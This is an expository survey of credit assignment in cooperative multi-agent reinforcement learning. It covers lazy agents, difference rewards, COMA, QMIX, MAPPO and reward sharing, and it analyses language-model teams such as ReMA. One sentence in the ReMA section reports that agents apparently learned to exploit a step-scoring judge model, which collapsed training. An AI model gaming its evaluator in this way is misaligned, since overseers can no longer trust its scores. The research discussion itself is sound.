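Even with value decomposition, agents with separate networks still suffered from laziness on the Fetch map with a single corridor. The corridor probably made one agent's exploration reduce the team's reward. A competent agent earns the team 8 points per round trip. If a clumsy partner blocks half of those trips, the team loses an average of 4 points per attempted trip while the partner earns nothing. Until the partner can complete trips itself, the team does better if the partner stays out of the way.

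When both agents used one network and each also received a label for its role, they learned this task perfectly. With a shared network, whatever one agent learns about carrying items is immediately available to the other, so one is less likely to fall behind. Sharing has drawbacks when agents need to behave differently, and it caused problems in Checkers, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's. The results show that a team reward can produce a lazy agent under one learning method and two working agents under another. However, the experimenters designed these small games to require coordination, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

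### A lazy reasoner in a language-model team

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found laziness in ReMA, a system in which two agents solve mathematics problems by taking turns. A planner breaks the problem down and comments on progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. Both are the same language model with different instructions. The only reward depends on the final answer, and every turn receives equal credit.

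In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner returned a blank reply. The planner then declared the work finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew.

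On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the trained pair 74.4%. New instructions that forbade trivial replies raised the trained pair's score to 75.6%. The instructions also required the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, so some of the gain may come from clearer roles. A fourth configuration scored 78.4%. It is probably the full method, which also rewards influential steps and scores 78.6% on this benchmark in the paper's main results.

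The first three scores are too close together to show much, since 0.6 percentage points is only three problems. The averages over seven benchmarks are better evidence:

| Model size | Untrained pair | Pair trained with ReMA | Single trained agent | Pair trained with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

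Training with ReMA improved the pair on average, despite the small drop on MATH500. But at every size the trained pair did worse than one agent trained alone, so adding the second agent at best gave no benefit.

### Whether the team reward is to blame

Zhang and colleagues blame the loss, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the model. ReMA uses a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The loss also divides each dialogue's effect by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn dialogue both end in a correct answer, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/4 in the long one. The model learns more strongly from the short dialogue, unless the long one's effect before division is at least twice as large. In the first 20 steps of training, dialogues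 with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

Contrary to Zhang and colleagues' claim, their formula implies that when both answers are wrong, the loss penalises the shorter dialogue more, because the larger weight also applies to penalties. If short and long dialogues are right equally often, the extra reinforcement and extra penalties cancel on average, since GRPO measures each answer against the mean of its group. Dividing by turns can therefore amplify an advantage that short dialogues already have, but it doesn't create one. Short dialogues might have that advantage early on if the reasoner's replies introduce more errors than they correct, which would put the reasoner in the position of the weaker footballer.

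The experiments suggest that the division is part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues restored it to their full method, accuracy on the OlympiadBench problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9%. When they instead left the division out and removed the reward for influence, accuracy fell to 45.3%. They also report that removing the division from ReMA reduces laziness but doesn't eliminate it.

The way ReMA applies its team reward is also partly to blame. If the planner solves the problem alone, the reasoner's blank reply receives the same credit as the planner's work, which is a spurious reward in a new setting. The shared network didn't prevent this, because the instructions let the model behave differently in each role. Scoring each turn separately didn't easily fix the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues added scores from a model trained to judge individual steps, training collapsed after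 about 30 steps, probably because the agents had learned to exploit the judge.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Dr. MAS*, based on a team of agents that answers questions by searching for documents. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and a third agent writes the answer. When the agents were three separate 7-billion-parameter models trained with standard GRPO, the team learned never to call the search agent and scored 28.0% on average. A single agent trained with the same method scored 42.1%.

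Feng and colleagues trace the failure to a mismatch between the group's average and the results of the agent being trained. Imagine ten attempts at a question. Eight succeed without a search, and two use the search agent, one successfully. The whole group has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09. The attempts with a search have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. In the formula that Feng and colleagues derive, the expected squared size of the search agent's updates grows by a factor of about

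(0.25 + (0.5 − 0.9)²) / 0.09 ≈ 4.6

Updates that large can wreck a policy before it has time to improve. When Feng and colleagues instead compared each agent's results with that agent's own mean and variance, the factor fell to 1 and the team's score rose to 43.8%. The reward was still the same shared outcome, so in this case the agents could learn from a team reward once the optimiser scaled it properly. But the failure was this severe in only one of the four search set-ups. In the other three, the correction added 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

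### How to detect a lazy agent

The simplest test is to replace an agent with one that does nothing and see whether the collective return falls. In the football team, if the weaker player never shoots and rarely gets the ball, replacing that player with an idle one would lower the return only slightly.

The test can mislead when agents depend on one another. In a version of Cleanup where apples grow only if at least three agents clean, removing one of exactly three cleaners stops the harvest, so each appears responsible for all of it. With four cleaners, removing any one changes nothing, so all four look lazy even though they are working. The radiology experiment had a related problem. Removing one agent's findings left the report-writing agent with an incomplete set, which it had not seen in training, so the change in quality depended partly on how well it could compensate.

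Substituting a competent agent as well as an idle one makes the test more informative. If the idle substitute doesn't change the collective return but the competent one raises it, the original agent was leaving useful work undone. The second substitution requires a competent policy for the role, which the designer may not have.

Measuring influence, as Zhang and colleagues did, doesn't require replacing any agent and can be done throughout training. But an influential turn isn't necessarily a useful one. A planner's wrong calculation may strongly influence the next turn, while a reasoner that carefully checks and confirms a correct step may change almost nothing, and so look as lazy as one that returned a blank response.

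## Methods that recover each agent's contribution from a team reward

Replacing an agent with an idle substitute shows how much the team would lose without that agent. A designer can use this difference as the agent's training reward, so that each agent learns from its own effect on the team's score.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), studied rewards of this kind for large groups of learners. An agent's difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had been absent, or had taken a fixed default action, while the others acted as they did:

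Dᵢ = G(actions of all agents) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by the default)

Suppose three agents deliver 4, 1 and 0 boxes, and the team scores 1 point per box, for a total of 5. Without the first agent the team would have scored 1, so that agent's difference reward is 4. The same subtraction gives the second agent 1 and the third 0. Under a team reward, all three would receive 5, and the third agent would be reinforced as much for doing nothing as the first would be for delivering four boxes.

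The subtracted score doesn't depend on what the agent does, because it is computed with the default action in place of the agent's own. A change of action that raises the team's score by 2 therefore also raises the agent's difference reward by 2. Suppose the first agent takes the second agent's box and delivers it. Its own deliveries rise from 4 to 5, so a reward for individual deliveries would encourage this. But the team still delivers 5 boxes, and would still have delivered 1 without the first agent, so the first agent's difference reward stays at 4.

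*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) calls a reward "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever the reward increases, and treats ease of learning as a separate property. A team reward is factored but hard to learn from in a large team. Difference rewards are also factored, and are usually much less noisy. In the earlier calculation, where n agents had independent rewards with variance 4, subtracting the other agents' rewards reduces the variance from 4n to 4. An agent then needs 32 trials of each action whether the team has 5 agents or 50, provided the comparison holds the random variation in the others' rewards fixed.

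In the contribution game, giving raises the group's total by 2. If the default action is to keep, a giver receives a difference reward of 2 and a keeper receives 0. If the default action is to give, a giver receives 0 and a keeper receives −2. In both cases, giving earns 2 more than keeping, whatever the other players do.

Because a difference reward ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the team reward, it can leave agents stuck in the same behaviour. If two hunters both hunt hare, either one still lowers its reward by switching to stag alone. The weaker footballer still lowers its training reward by shooting, so it stops practising.

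In Cleanup, an agent that cleans the river adds nothing to the team's score at that step because the apples grow later, so a difference reward based on that step's score would be 0. The designer has to compare scores over the rest of the episode to give the cleaner any credit.

### Choosing the default action

The default doesn't change which action is best for an agent, but it can change how quickly the agent learns. *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by Wolpert and Tumer, tested this with 60 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors produced a total enjoyment of y × e^(−y/3), which is highest with three visitors. The team's score was the total enjoyment over the week. In other versions of the game, agents attended between two and six nights, and the bar could comfortably hold more visitors.

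The experiments compared three defaults: staying at home, attending every night, and attending one seventh of every night. The last is an average of the agent's possible choices, and no agent could choose it. In versions where each agent attended more nights, the average default rose in proportion.

The average default worked well in every version. The stay-at-home default did slightly worse as the number of nights increased. The default of attending every night did poorly when agents chose only a few nights, because the subtracted score then included an imaginary extra visitor on each night the agent had skipped. The agent's reward therefore varied with crowds unrelated to its choice. When agents attended six nights out of seven, this default was close to the average one and did as well. The team reward did poorly throughout and got much worse as the number of nights increased. In a related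 test with different group sizes, Wolpert and Tumer found that the team reward worked adequately for small groups but got worse as the groups grew.

The average default was better, but it required an agent to know the attendance on all seven nights. With staying at home as the default, an agent that chose one night needed to know only that night's attendance.

In other tasks, a designer may have to run a simulator to find out what would have happened without an agent. Each agent needs its own comparison at every step, so 50 agents acting for 1,000 steps require 50,000 comparisons. Sunehag and colleagues also object that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the whole system's state.

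### When two agents do the same job

Suppose two agents both reach a target worth 10, and one would have been enough. If either agent were removed, the team would still score 10, so each agent's difference reward is 0. If three cleaners are each indispensable to a harvest, each receives the whole harvest as its difference reward, and the three rewards add up to three times the team's score.

A Shapley division gives each agent the average amount it raises the team's score on joining, taken over every order in which the agents could have joined. These shares always add up to the team's score. At the shared target, whichever agent joins first adds 10 and the other adds 0, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each agent 5. The agents that delivered boxes get 4, 1 and 0, as before, because none of their contributions depends on who joined earlier.

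A Shapley division can be a worse training reward than a difference reward, even though it looks fairer. Suppose two agents share a target worth 10, and nobody has visited a second target worth 3. If one agent moves to the second target, the team's score rises from 10 to 13. That agent's difference reward rises from 0 to 3, so training on it encourages the move. But its Shapley share falls from 5 to 3, so an agent trained on that share learns to stay at the larger target, and the team scores 3 less than it could.

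The exact division also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the score of every possible subgroup. Five agents have 32 subgroups, counting the empty one, and 20 agents have more than a million.

### A learned comparison: COMA

Wolpert and Tumer's theory favoured rewarding each agent with the team's score minus the average score over the actions it might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each. But as an agent learns from this reward, its action probabilities change, which changes the reward. Wolpert and Tumer avoided this by using a fixed average.

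*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method for estimating each agent's contribution to a team reward. Like related methods, it uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward and help train the policy. COMA's critic estimates the team's future return from the state of the whole game and every agent's action. Agents need the critic only during training, and afterwards each acts on its own observations.

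For agent a, the training signal is

Aᵃ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′) Q(s, u with agent a's action replaced by u′)

Here s is the state, u is the joint action, Q is the critic's estimate, and πᵃ(u′) is the probability that agent a chooses action u′. Suppose the critic estimates a team return of 12 if an agent cleans and 10 if it doesn't, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If the agent cleans a quarter of the time, the average estimate is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 10 = 10.5. Cleaning therefore gets a signal of +1.5 and not cleaning gets −0.5. If the teammates' actions add 100 to both estimates, the signals stay the same.

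The average is a baseline, a quantity subtracted to reduce noise. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias learning as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took. COMA's baseline depends on the agent's policy but not on the action it picks, so the baseline's expected effect on the update is zero.

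COMA needs no simulator or default action because its critic estimates the value of an agent's alternative actions. To limit the number of outputs, Foerster and colleagues gave the critic the other agents' actions as inputs and had it output one value for each action the agent could take. With five agents and three actions each, the critic has 3 outputs instead of 243. The method still relies on the critic being accurate about actions the agent rarely takes. In battles between small groups of units in the video game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better on average than the other multi-agent methods of this family that they tested.

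### Splitting the team's value

Value-decomposition networks learn each agent's contribution from the team reward, without comparing what happened with an alternative or requiring anyone to specify each agent's share. Each agent has a network that uses that agent's observations to assign a value to each of its possible actions. During training, the algorithm adds the values of the chosen actions to predict the team's return. It then compares this prediction with the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next step, and uses the error to adjust every agent's network.

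A sum is highest when every agent picks the action with its own highest number, so five agents with three actions each can find the best predicted joint action by comparing 15 numbers instead of 243 combinations.

But a sum can't represent every game. The first game in the table comes from *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020). The second is the game with two targets, where target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 3. The "closest sum" columns give the predictions with the smallest squared error when the agents try all four combinations equally often.

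| Joint action | First game | Closest sum | Two targets | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | 10 | 13.25 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 13 | 9.75 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 13 | 9.75 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 3 | 6.25 |

In any sum of two separate values, the first and last rows must add up to the same total as the middle two. In the first game, those totals are 8 and 2, so no such sum can match the rewards exactly. B, B has the highest value in the closest sum, so the agents choose correctly even though the predictions are inaccurate. In the game with two targets, A, A has the highest value in the closest sum, so both agents go to the same target and the team gets 10 instead of 13. The closest sum changes as the agents' choices change, so learning won't necessarily stop at A, A.

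A similar problem arises in the earlier game where independent learners settled for 5 instead of 10. If the agents explore all joint actions equally often, the closest additive prediction is 5 for the joint action C, C and −1 for the best joint action, A, A. An additive prediction therefore doesn't solve the coordination problem in this game, though Sunehag and colleagues argue that training the agents' values together reduces it, which may be true in other games.

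Rashid and colleagues replaced the sum with a more flexible combination in a method called QMIX. A mixing network combines the agents' numbers under one restriction, that raising an agent's number must never lower the team's predicted return:

∂Q_team / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a

The mixing network satisfies this by using only non-negative weights. Other networks generate those weights from the full state of the game, so the combination can vary with the situation. Each agent can still act by picking the action it values most, and the mixing network isn't needed after training. QMIX can represent the first game exactly. If each agent values A at 0 and B at 1, the formula q₁ + q₂ + 6q₁q₂ gives 0 for AA, 1 for AB and BA, and 8 for BB.

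If the payoff for A, A changes from 0 to 2, QMIX can no longer represent the game. An agent then does better with A when its partner plays A (2 against 1) and better with B when its partner plays B (8 against 1), so no single ranking of its actions fits both cases. The game with two targets has the reverse problem, because each agent should go to the target the other doesn't. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes an idealised version of the training, in which the algorithm repeatedly calculates target values and then finds the closest values QMIX can represent. It cites earlier work showing that this restriction can keep QMIX from learning the best policy, and that more random exploration makes the problem worse.

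QMIX outperformed COMA, value-decomposition networks and independent learners in Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft battles, with large gains on the harder maps. But the number it computes for each agent is hard to interpret as credit. Rashid and colleagues point out that even when a method simply adds the agents' numbers, an individual agent's number doesn't estimate an expected return.

In *Locality Matters*, Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021) developed a method that learns explicit local rewards when only a team reward is available. They proved a bound on the reward lost while learning in a simplified problem with one choice per round. With ten agents and three actions each, if the agents' contributions separate completely, the part of the bound that depends on the number of actions is about 44 times smaller than for a learner that treats every joint action separately (proportional to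 √30 rather than √59,049). The advantage depends on the task dividing into nearly separate parts, which is least likely when agents interfere with each other.

### Influence in language-model teams

To stop the reasoner in ReMA from earning full credit for blank replies, Zhang and colleagues added a reward based on their measure of each turn's influence on the next. They compare this reward to a Shapley division. A single measurement may reflect a turn's wording more than its content, so they average the influence of turns with nearly the same meaning from many dialogues. A small language model converts each turn into a vector, and two turns count as similar if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

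The printed formula takes the difference between the next turn's log-probabilities with and without the hidden turn. The order of subtraction would favour the least influential turns, so a later step presumably reverses the sign.

The method only loosely resembles a Shapley division, because it averages over dialogues and always removes one turn from an otherwise complete history, without considering smaller combinations of turns. If two turns make the same point, removing either one may change little, so both get low credit, like the two agents at one target.

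Zhang and colleagues also let the reasoner discard its earlier replies and restart. A restart receives +1 if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases. After normalisation, the training signal is the outcome reward plus 0.1 times the influence and 0.1 times the restart reward.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model without each part of the method in turn:

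| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| With division by number of turns restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Without influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Removing the influence reward lowered the average score by 6.4 percentage points, more than restoring the division (5.1) or removing restarts (2.8). The AIME24 differences are small, since 6.7 points is only two of that test's 30 problems. But the order is the same or tied on all four tests, which makes the benefit of the influence reward more credible. Training was also more stable with the full method, while ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps.

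Unlike a difference reward, an influence reward can rise when the team's score doesn't, because misleading turns also influence other agents. The influence reward's small weight and the outcome reward limit the incentive to produce such turns, but they don't remove it.

### Whether teams need individual credit

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparison in which a simpler method, training agents on one shared reward with PPO, did surprisingly well. In the version called MAPPO, a critic with information about the whole game predicts the team's return, and the algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than predicted. The critic doesn't calculate each agent's contribution. In a second version, IPPO, each agent's critic uses only what that agent sees.

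Yu and colleagues gave QMIX a hyperparameter search as large as the one for their own methods. StarCraft results are median win rates, football results are success rates, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has a maximum score of 25:

| Task | MAPPO | IPPO | Value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 6 units against 8 | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% (QMIX) |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% (QMIX) |
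| Football, 3 attackers against 1 defender | 88.0% | same as MAPPO | 8.1% (QMIX) |
| Hanabi, 2 players | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.83 (value-decomposition networks) |
| Hanabi, 5 players | 23.04 | 20.75 | 21.28 (value-decomposition networks) |

These tasks include some of the widest gaps. QMIX also won more than 85% of its battles on most StarCraft maps. RODE, a more elaborate method, did better than MAPPO on four of 14 maps with the same amount of experience. Still, the results are strong evidence that a team can learn difficult tasks from a shared reward without explicitly calculating each agent's credit.

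These results don't show that credit assignment is unimportant. MAPPO's critic removes the noise that comes from some situations being easier than others, but the noise from teammates' current choices remains, and the algorithm has to average it out over many games. In nearly all the tasks, the agents also shared one network, which had protected agents from laziness in Fetch. Yu and colleagues didn't compare MAPPO with COMA or difference rewards.

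Experiments with language models in 2025 and 2026 have reopened the question of whether individual credit helps. It helped Ben-Gal's nine agents and Zhang and colleagues' two agents, but not the radiology team. The experiments differ too much in their tasks and methods to show why.

### Individual credit without rivalry

Zohar and colleagues warn that agents trained naively on local rewards may become greedy and fail to cooperate. The bar game shows how a difference reward can avoid this. With 60 agents and a bar that is most enjoyable with three visitors, the team does best if three agents attend on each of six nights and the other 42 all go on the seventh. Total enjoyment is then about 6.6, versus 3.4 if the agents spread evenly over the week.

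If the visitors on a night share its enjoyment equally, each agent on a quiet night gets 0.37, while each agent in the crowd gets less than a millionth. An agent trained on its individual reward would therefore move from the crowd to a quiet night, where it would get 0.26. But as the fourth visitor, it would lower that night's total from 1.10 to 1.05, and the crowded night would hardly improve.

If the default is staying at home, the agent's difference reward is about −0.05 on the quiet night and almost exactly 0 on the crowded one, so it learns to stay with the crowd. Each agent has its own training reward, but none can increase it by making the team worse off. In Wolpert and Tumer's experiments where each agent attended one night, learners with the average default quickly reached the best possible total. In this example, the best possible total leaves 42 of the 60 agents with almost no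 enjoyment.

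## Sharing only part of the reward

Unlike difference rewards, reward sharing requires only the agents' individual rewards. When agents share part of their rewards, each one benefits when the others do well but still learns mainly from the rewards of its own actions.

### The exchange rule

Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its individual reward and divides the remainder equally among the other n − 1. Agent i's training reward is

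Tᵢ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' individual rewards)

If s is 1, each agent learns only from its own reward. If s is 1/n, all rewards have equal weight, so each agent learns from the team's average reward. The group's total reward is the same for any s, because any reward one agent gives up goes to the others.

In the contribution game with n players, giving 1 unit changes the giver's individual reward by 3/n − 1 and raises each other player's by 3/n. The giver's training reward therefore changes by

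s(3/n − 1) + (1 − s)(3/n) = 3/n − s

Giving pays when s is below 3/n, which is 0.6 with five players and 0.06 with fifty.

| Players | Giving pays if s is below | s under a team reward | Weight of own reward relative to one other player's, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.1 |

In a group of fifty, each player has to give away 94% of its rewards. That share is divided among 49 others, so each player still counts its own reward about three times as heavily as any other single player's.

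For five players, keeping 0.6 of their own reward is equivalent to repressing half the competition in Frank's model, where this raised group output only from 0.20 to 0.33. In the contribution game, keeping just under 0.6 raises the group's total from 5 to 15. Each player in this game faces the same trade-off on every unit, so if giving one unit is worthwhile, giving all of them is best.

### How much self-interest a game allows

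*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines the self-interest level as the largest fraction s of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperating is still in each agent's interest, whatever the others do. A high level means a little sharing is enough. In the paper's two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 and the other player gains 3, so cooperation changes the cooperator's training reward by −s + 3(1 − s). This is positive when s is below 0.75.

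If cooperation always increases the group's total reward, a team reward makes cooperation the better choice, so the level is at least 1/n.

Apt and Schäfer (2011) define an older measure in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add α times the group's total to each player's reward, and the selfishness level is the smallest α that makes the best group outcome an equilibrium. To find it, they divide a player's gain from abandoning that outcome by the group's loss. In the contribution game with five players, keeping one's unit gains a player 0.4 and reduces the group's total by 2, so the selfishness level is 0.2. With fifty players, it is 0.94/2, or 0.47. These are the same thresholds as before in different units. When α is 0.2, a player's own reward has a weight of 1.2 and each other player's has a weight of 0.2, a ratio of six to one.

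The two measures give different results for the Stag Hunt in which hunting together gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while its partner gets 3. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. The self-interest level is 2/3, because players must share at least a third of their rewards before cooperating with a defector is worthwhile. The selfishness level, which is Apt and Schäfer's measure, therefore doesn't account for the fear of cooperating alone. Willis and colleagues also object that it doesn't explain where the additional reward comes from. Their objection matters if agents are exchanging real income, but not if a designer is only changing a training signal.

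Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons. A two-player example shows how this can happen. Each player takes an amount x from a common stock and earns x × (1 − the total taken). The group does best if each player takes 0.25 and earns 0.125. If one player takes 0.251 instead, it gains 0.000249 and the group loses 0.000001. The gain is 249 times the loss, and the ratio keeps rising as the extra amount shrinks. Only a full team reward removes the incentive to take slightly too much, although the excess becomes tiny when players share a lot of the reward.

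### When equal sharing is wasteful or not enough

Equal sharing can give agents more of one another's rewards than they need. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, where a player who cooperates lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the next player's by 3. If each player shares equally with the other two, it can keep at most 60% of its reward, or players will gain by refusing to cooperate. But each player's choice affects only one other player, so it needs a share of only that player's reward. If each player gives a quarter of its reward to the neighbour whose cooperation it depends on, everyone can keep 75%. Willis and colleagues find such arrangements with a linear program that checks every combination of choices, so the work grows exponentially with the number of players.

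Equal sharing also can't assign different roles to identical agents. In another game, three players earn 7 in total if exactly two cooperate but only 6 if all three do. At s = 0.6, any outcome with two cooperators is an equilibrium, but equal sharing doesn't determine which player should defect. Unequal transfers can assign the roles if the players choose the defector in advance, but the players then keep only 3/11 of their own rewards.

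### Measuring the level in Harvest and Cleanup

Nobody can calculate the self-interest level of Harvest or Cleanup by hand, because the games have too many possible policies. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training selfish agents and then making them share more and more of their rewards until the group recovered. If agents that have learned to be selfish switch to cooperation at some s, selfish behaviour is probably not stable at that s.

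The experiment used seven agents, each with its own network trained by PPO, and was repeated with five random seeds. Training began with one agent and added the others one at a time, with individual rewards and 9,000 episodes at each stage. In Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the orchard productive in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped it. The experimenters then lowered s in steps to 1/7, a full team reward, starting each step from the policies learned in the previous one. The table gives the mean collective return near the thresholds.

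| Fraction kept (s) | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

The estimate is the largest s at which the mean return isn't statistically worse than the best mean return. It lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup. At the lower end of these ranges, an agent weights its own apple 2.5 times as heavily as another agent's in Harvest and twice as heavily in Cleanup.

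The Harvest threshold is fairly clear, since the return almost doubles between 0.33 and 0.29 and all five runs had recovered by 0.29. The Cleanup estimate is weaker. The difference between 0.29 and 0.25 has a p-value of 0.06, which counts as significant only because the experimenters set the cut-off at 0.1. At the more usual 0.05, the estimate would be between 0.29 and 0.33, as in Harvest. The agents had also trained for longer at each lower value of s, so the extra training may explain part of the recovery.

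A separate test partly addresses that concern. The experimenters started with policies that had learned to play alone, then trained seven agents together with a fixed s. The agents did not learn to cooperate with individual rewards. They learned to cooperate under a full team reward and at the estimated self-interest level, and did so more slowly at a slightly higher s. In both games, the estimated level gave better results than the other settings, including the full team reward.

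Willis and colleagues conjecture that credit assignment is easier for an agent that keeps more of its own reward, and that this may prevent laziness. The earlier noise calculation supports this only for actions that benefit the agent itself. With seven agents and a team reward, an agent needs 224 trials of each action, regardless of who benefits. At s = 0.25, it needs 80 trials for an action that benefits itself and 320 for one that benefits others. Partial sharing should therefore make it easier to learn to find apples and harder to learn to clean the river, though the first effect may outweigh the second.

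Even with a full team reward, seven agents together collected less in Harvest than one agent had collected alone. All seven would have been better off if one had followed the solitary agent's policy while the other six waited in an empty corner.

### The cleaner that eats no apples

In a recording from before the agents in Cleanup shared rewards, three of them cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped growing. After training with reward sharing, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner that harvested nothing.

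At s = 0.25, the cleaner receives an eighth of the reward for every apple that another agent eats. Suppose the six harvesters eat about 767 apples each, 4,600 in total. If the reward is really transferred, the cleaner ends up with 575 and each harvester with about 671, and the equality measure E is 0.98. If the transfers exist only in the training signal, the cleaner still learns to clean, but its income is 0 and E is 0.86.

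### A game that only looked like a dilemma

Willis and colleagues ran the same procedure on a game called Externality Mushrooms, in which five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 split among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Presumably, selfish agents would eat red mushrooms and sharing rewards would help.

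Sharing slightly lowered the collective return. When the experimenters mixed cooperative and defecting policies, the collective return was highest with one defector. This does not meet their definition of a dilemma, which requires that cooperation always help the group. Individual agents were generally better off with the cooperative policies.

Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green one gets only 0.4 immediately, but it also gets 0.4 for each extra green mushroom that anyone eats later. Selfish agents trained in a full group from the start didn't learn this and ate almost nothing but red. Agents trained first alone and then in growing groups did learn it, perhaps because a green mushroom is worth more to each agent when fewer agents share it. The full group did poorly because its agents had difficulty learning about delayed rewards, and reward sharing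 was the wrong remedy for that.

### When altruism makes an equilibrium worse

In congestion games, players who care about the group can stay in a bad arrangement that selfish players would abandon. Suppose two drivers share a network where the main road takes each driver 3 minutes times the number of cars on it, and side roads A and B each take 5 minutes times the number of cars on that road. Driver 1 can take the main road and then A, or B alone. Driver 2 can take the main road and then B, or A alone.

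| Choice of routes | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the main road | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Only driver 1 avoids the main road | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Both avoid the main road | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If both start on the main road, a selfish driver 1 switches to save a minute, and driver 2 then switches to save eight, which brings the total down from 22 minutes to 10. If both drivers learn from the total, neither switches first, because switching alone would raise it to 23. The best arrangement is still an equilibrium, but now so is both drivers staying on the main road. With partial sharing, the drivers can get stuck there once s falls below 2/3.

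The price of anarchy measures this kind of loss as the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) showed that the worst-case ratio rises with altruism in congestion games where delays grow in proportion to traffic, and in games where players split the cost of shared facilities. The paper also cites an exact bound by Caragiannis and colleagues for drivers who are all equally altruistic. If each driver gives a weight of 1 − α to its own delay and α to everyone's total, the worst case is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which is 2.5 for selfish drivers (α = 0) and 3 for fully altruistic ones (α = 1).

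There are exceptions. When every player chooses a single resource from the same list, Chen and colleagues' bound falls as altruism rises. If each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, full altruism removes all inefficiency, according to *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024). But traffic that mixes fully altruistic and selfish drivers can still do badly. In the networks Brown studied in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020), the worst-case harm was greatest when exactly half the traffic was altruistic.

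These bounds describe the worst equilibrium in the worst game. They show that more sharing doesn't always give a better outcome, but not how often learning agents would end up in that equilibrium.

### Letting agents decide what to transfer

In the methods described so far, the designer chooses s. Agents with different owners might have to arrange reward transfers themselves, and researchers have given them several ways to do so.

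The simplest way to share part of a reward is gifting. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tested it with ten selfish learners in Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest, where agents can shoot rivals out of play with a beam. Lupu and Precup added a second beam that splits a gift of 1 among the agents it reaches. In one version, the gift came out of the giver's own reward. In the other two, agents gave from a budget they could not spend on themselves, either a fixed 40 per episode or 1 for every two apples collected.

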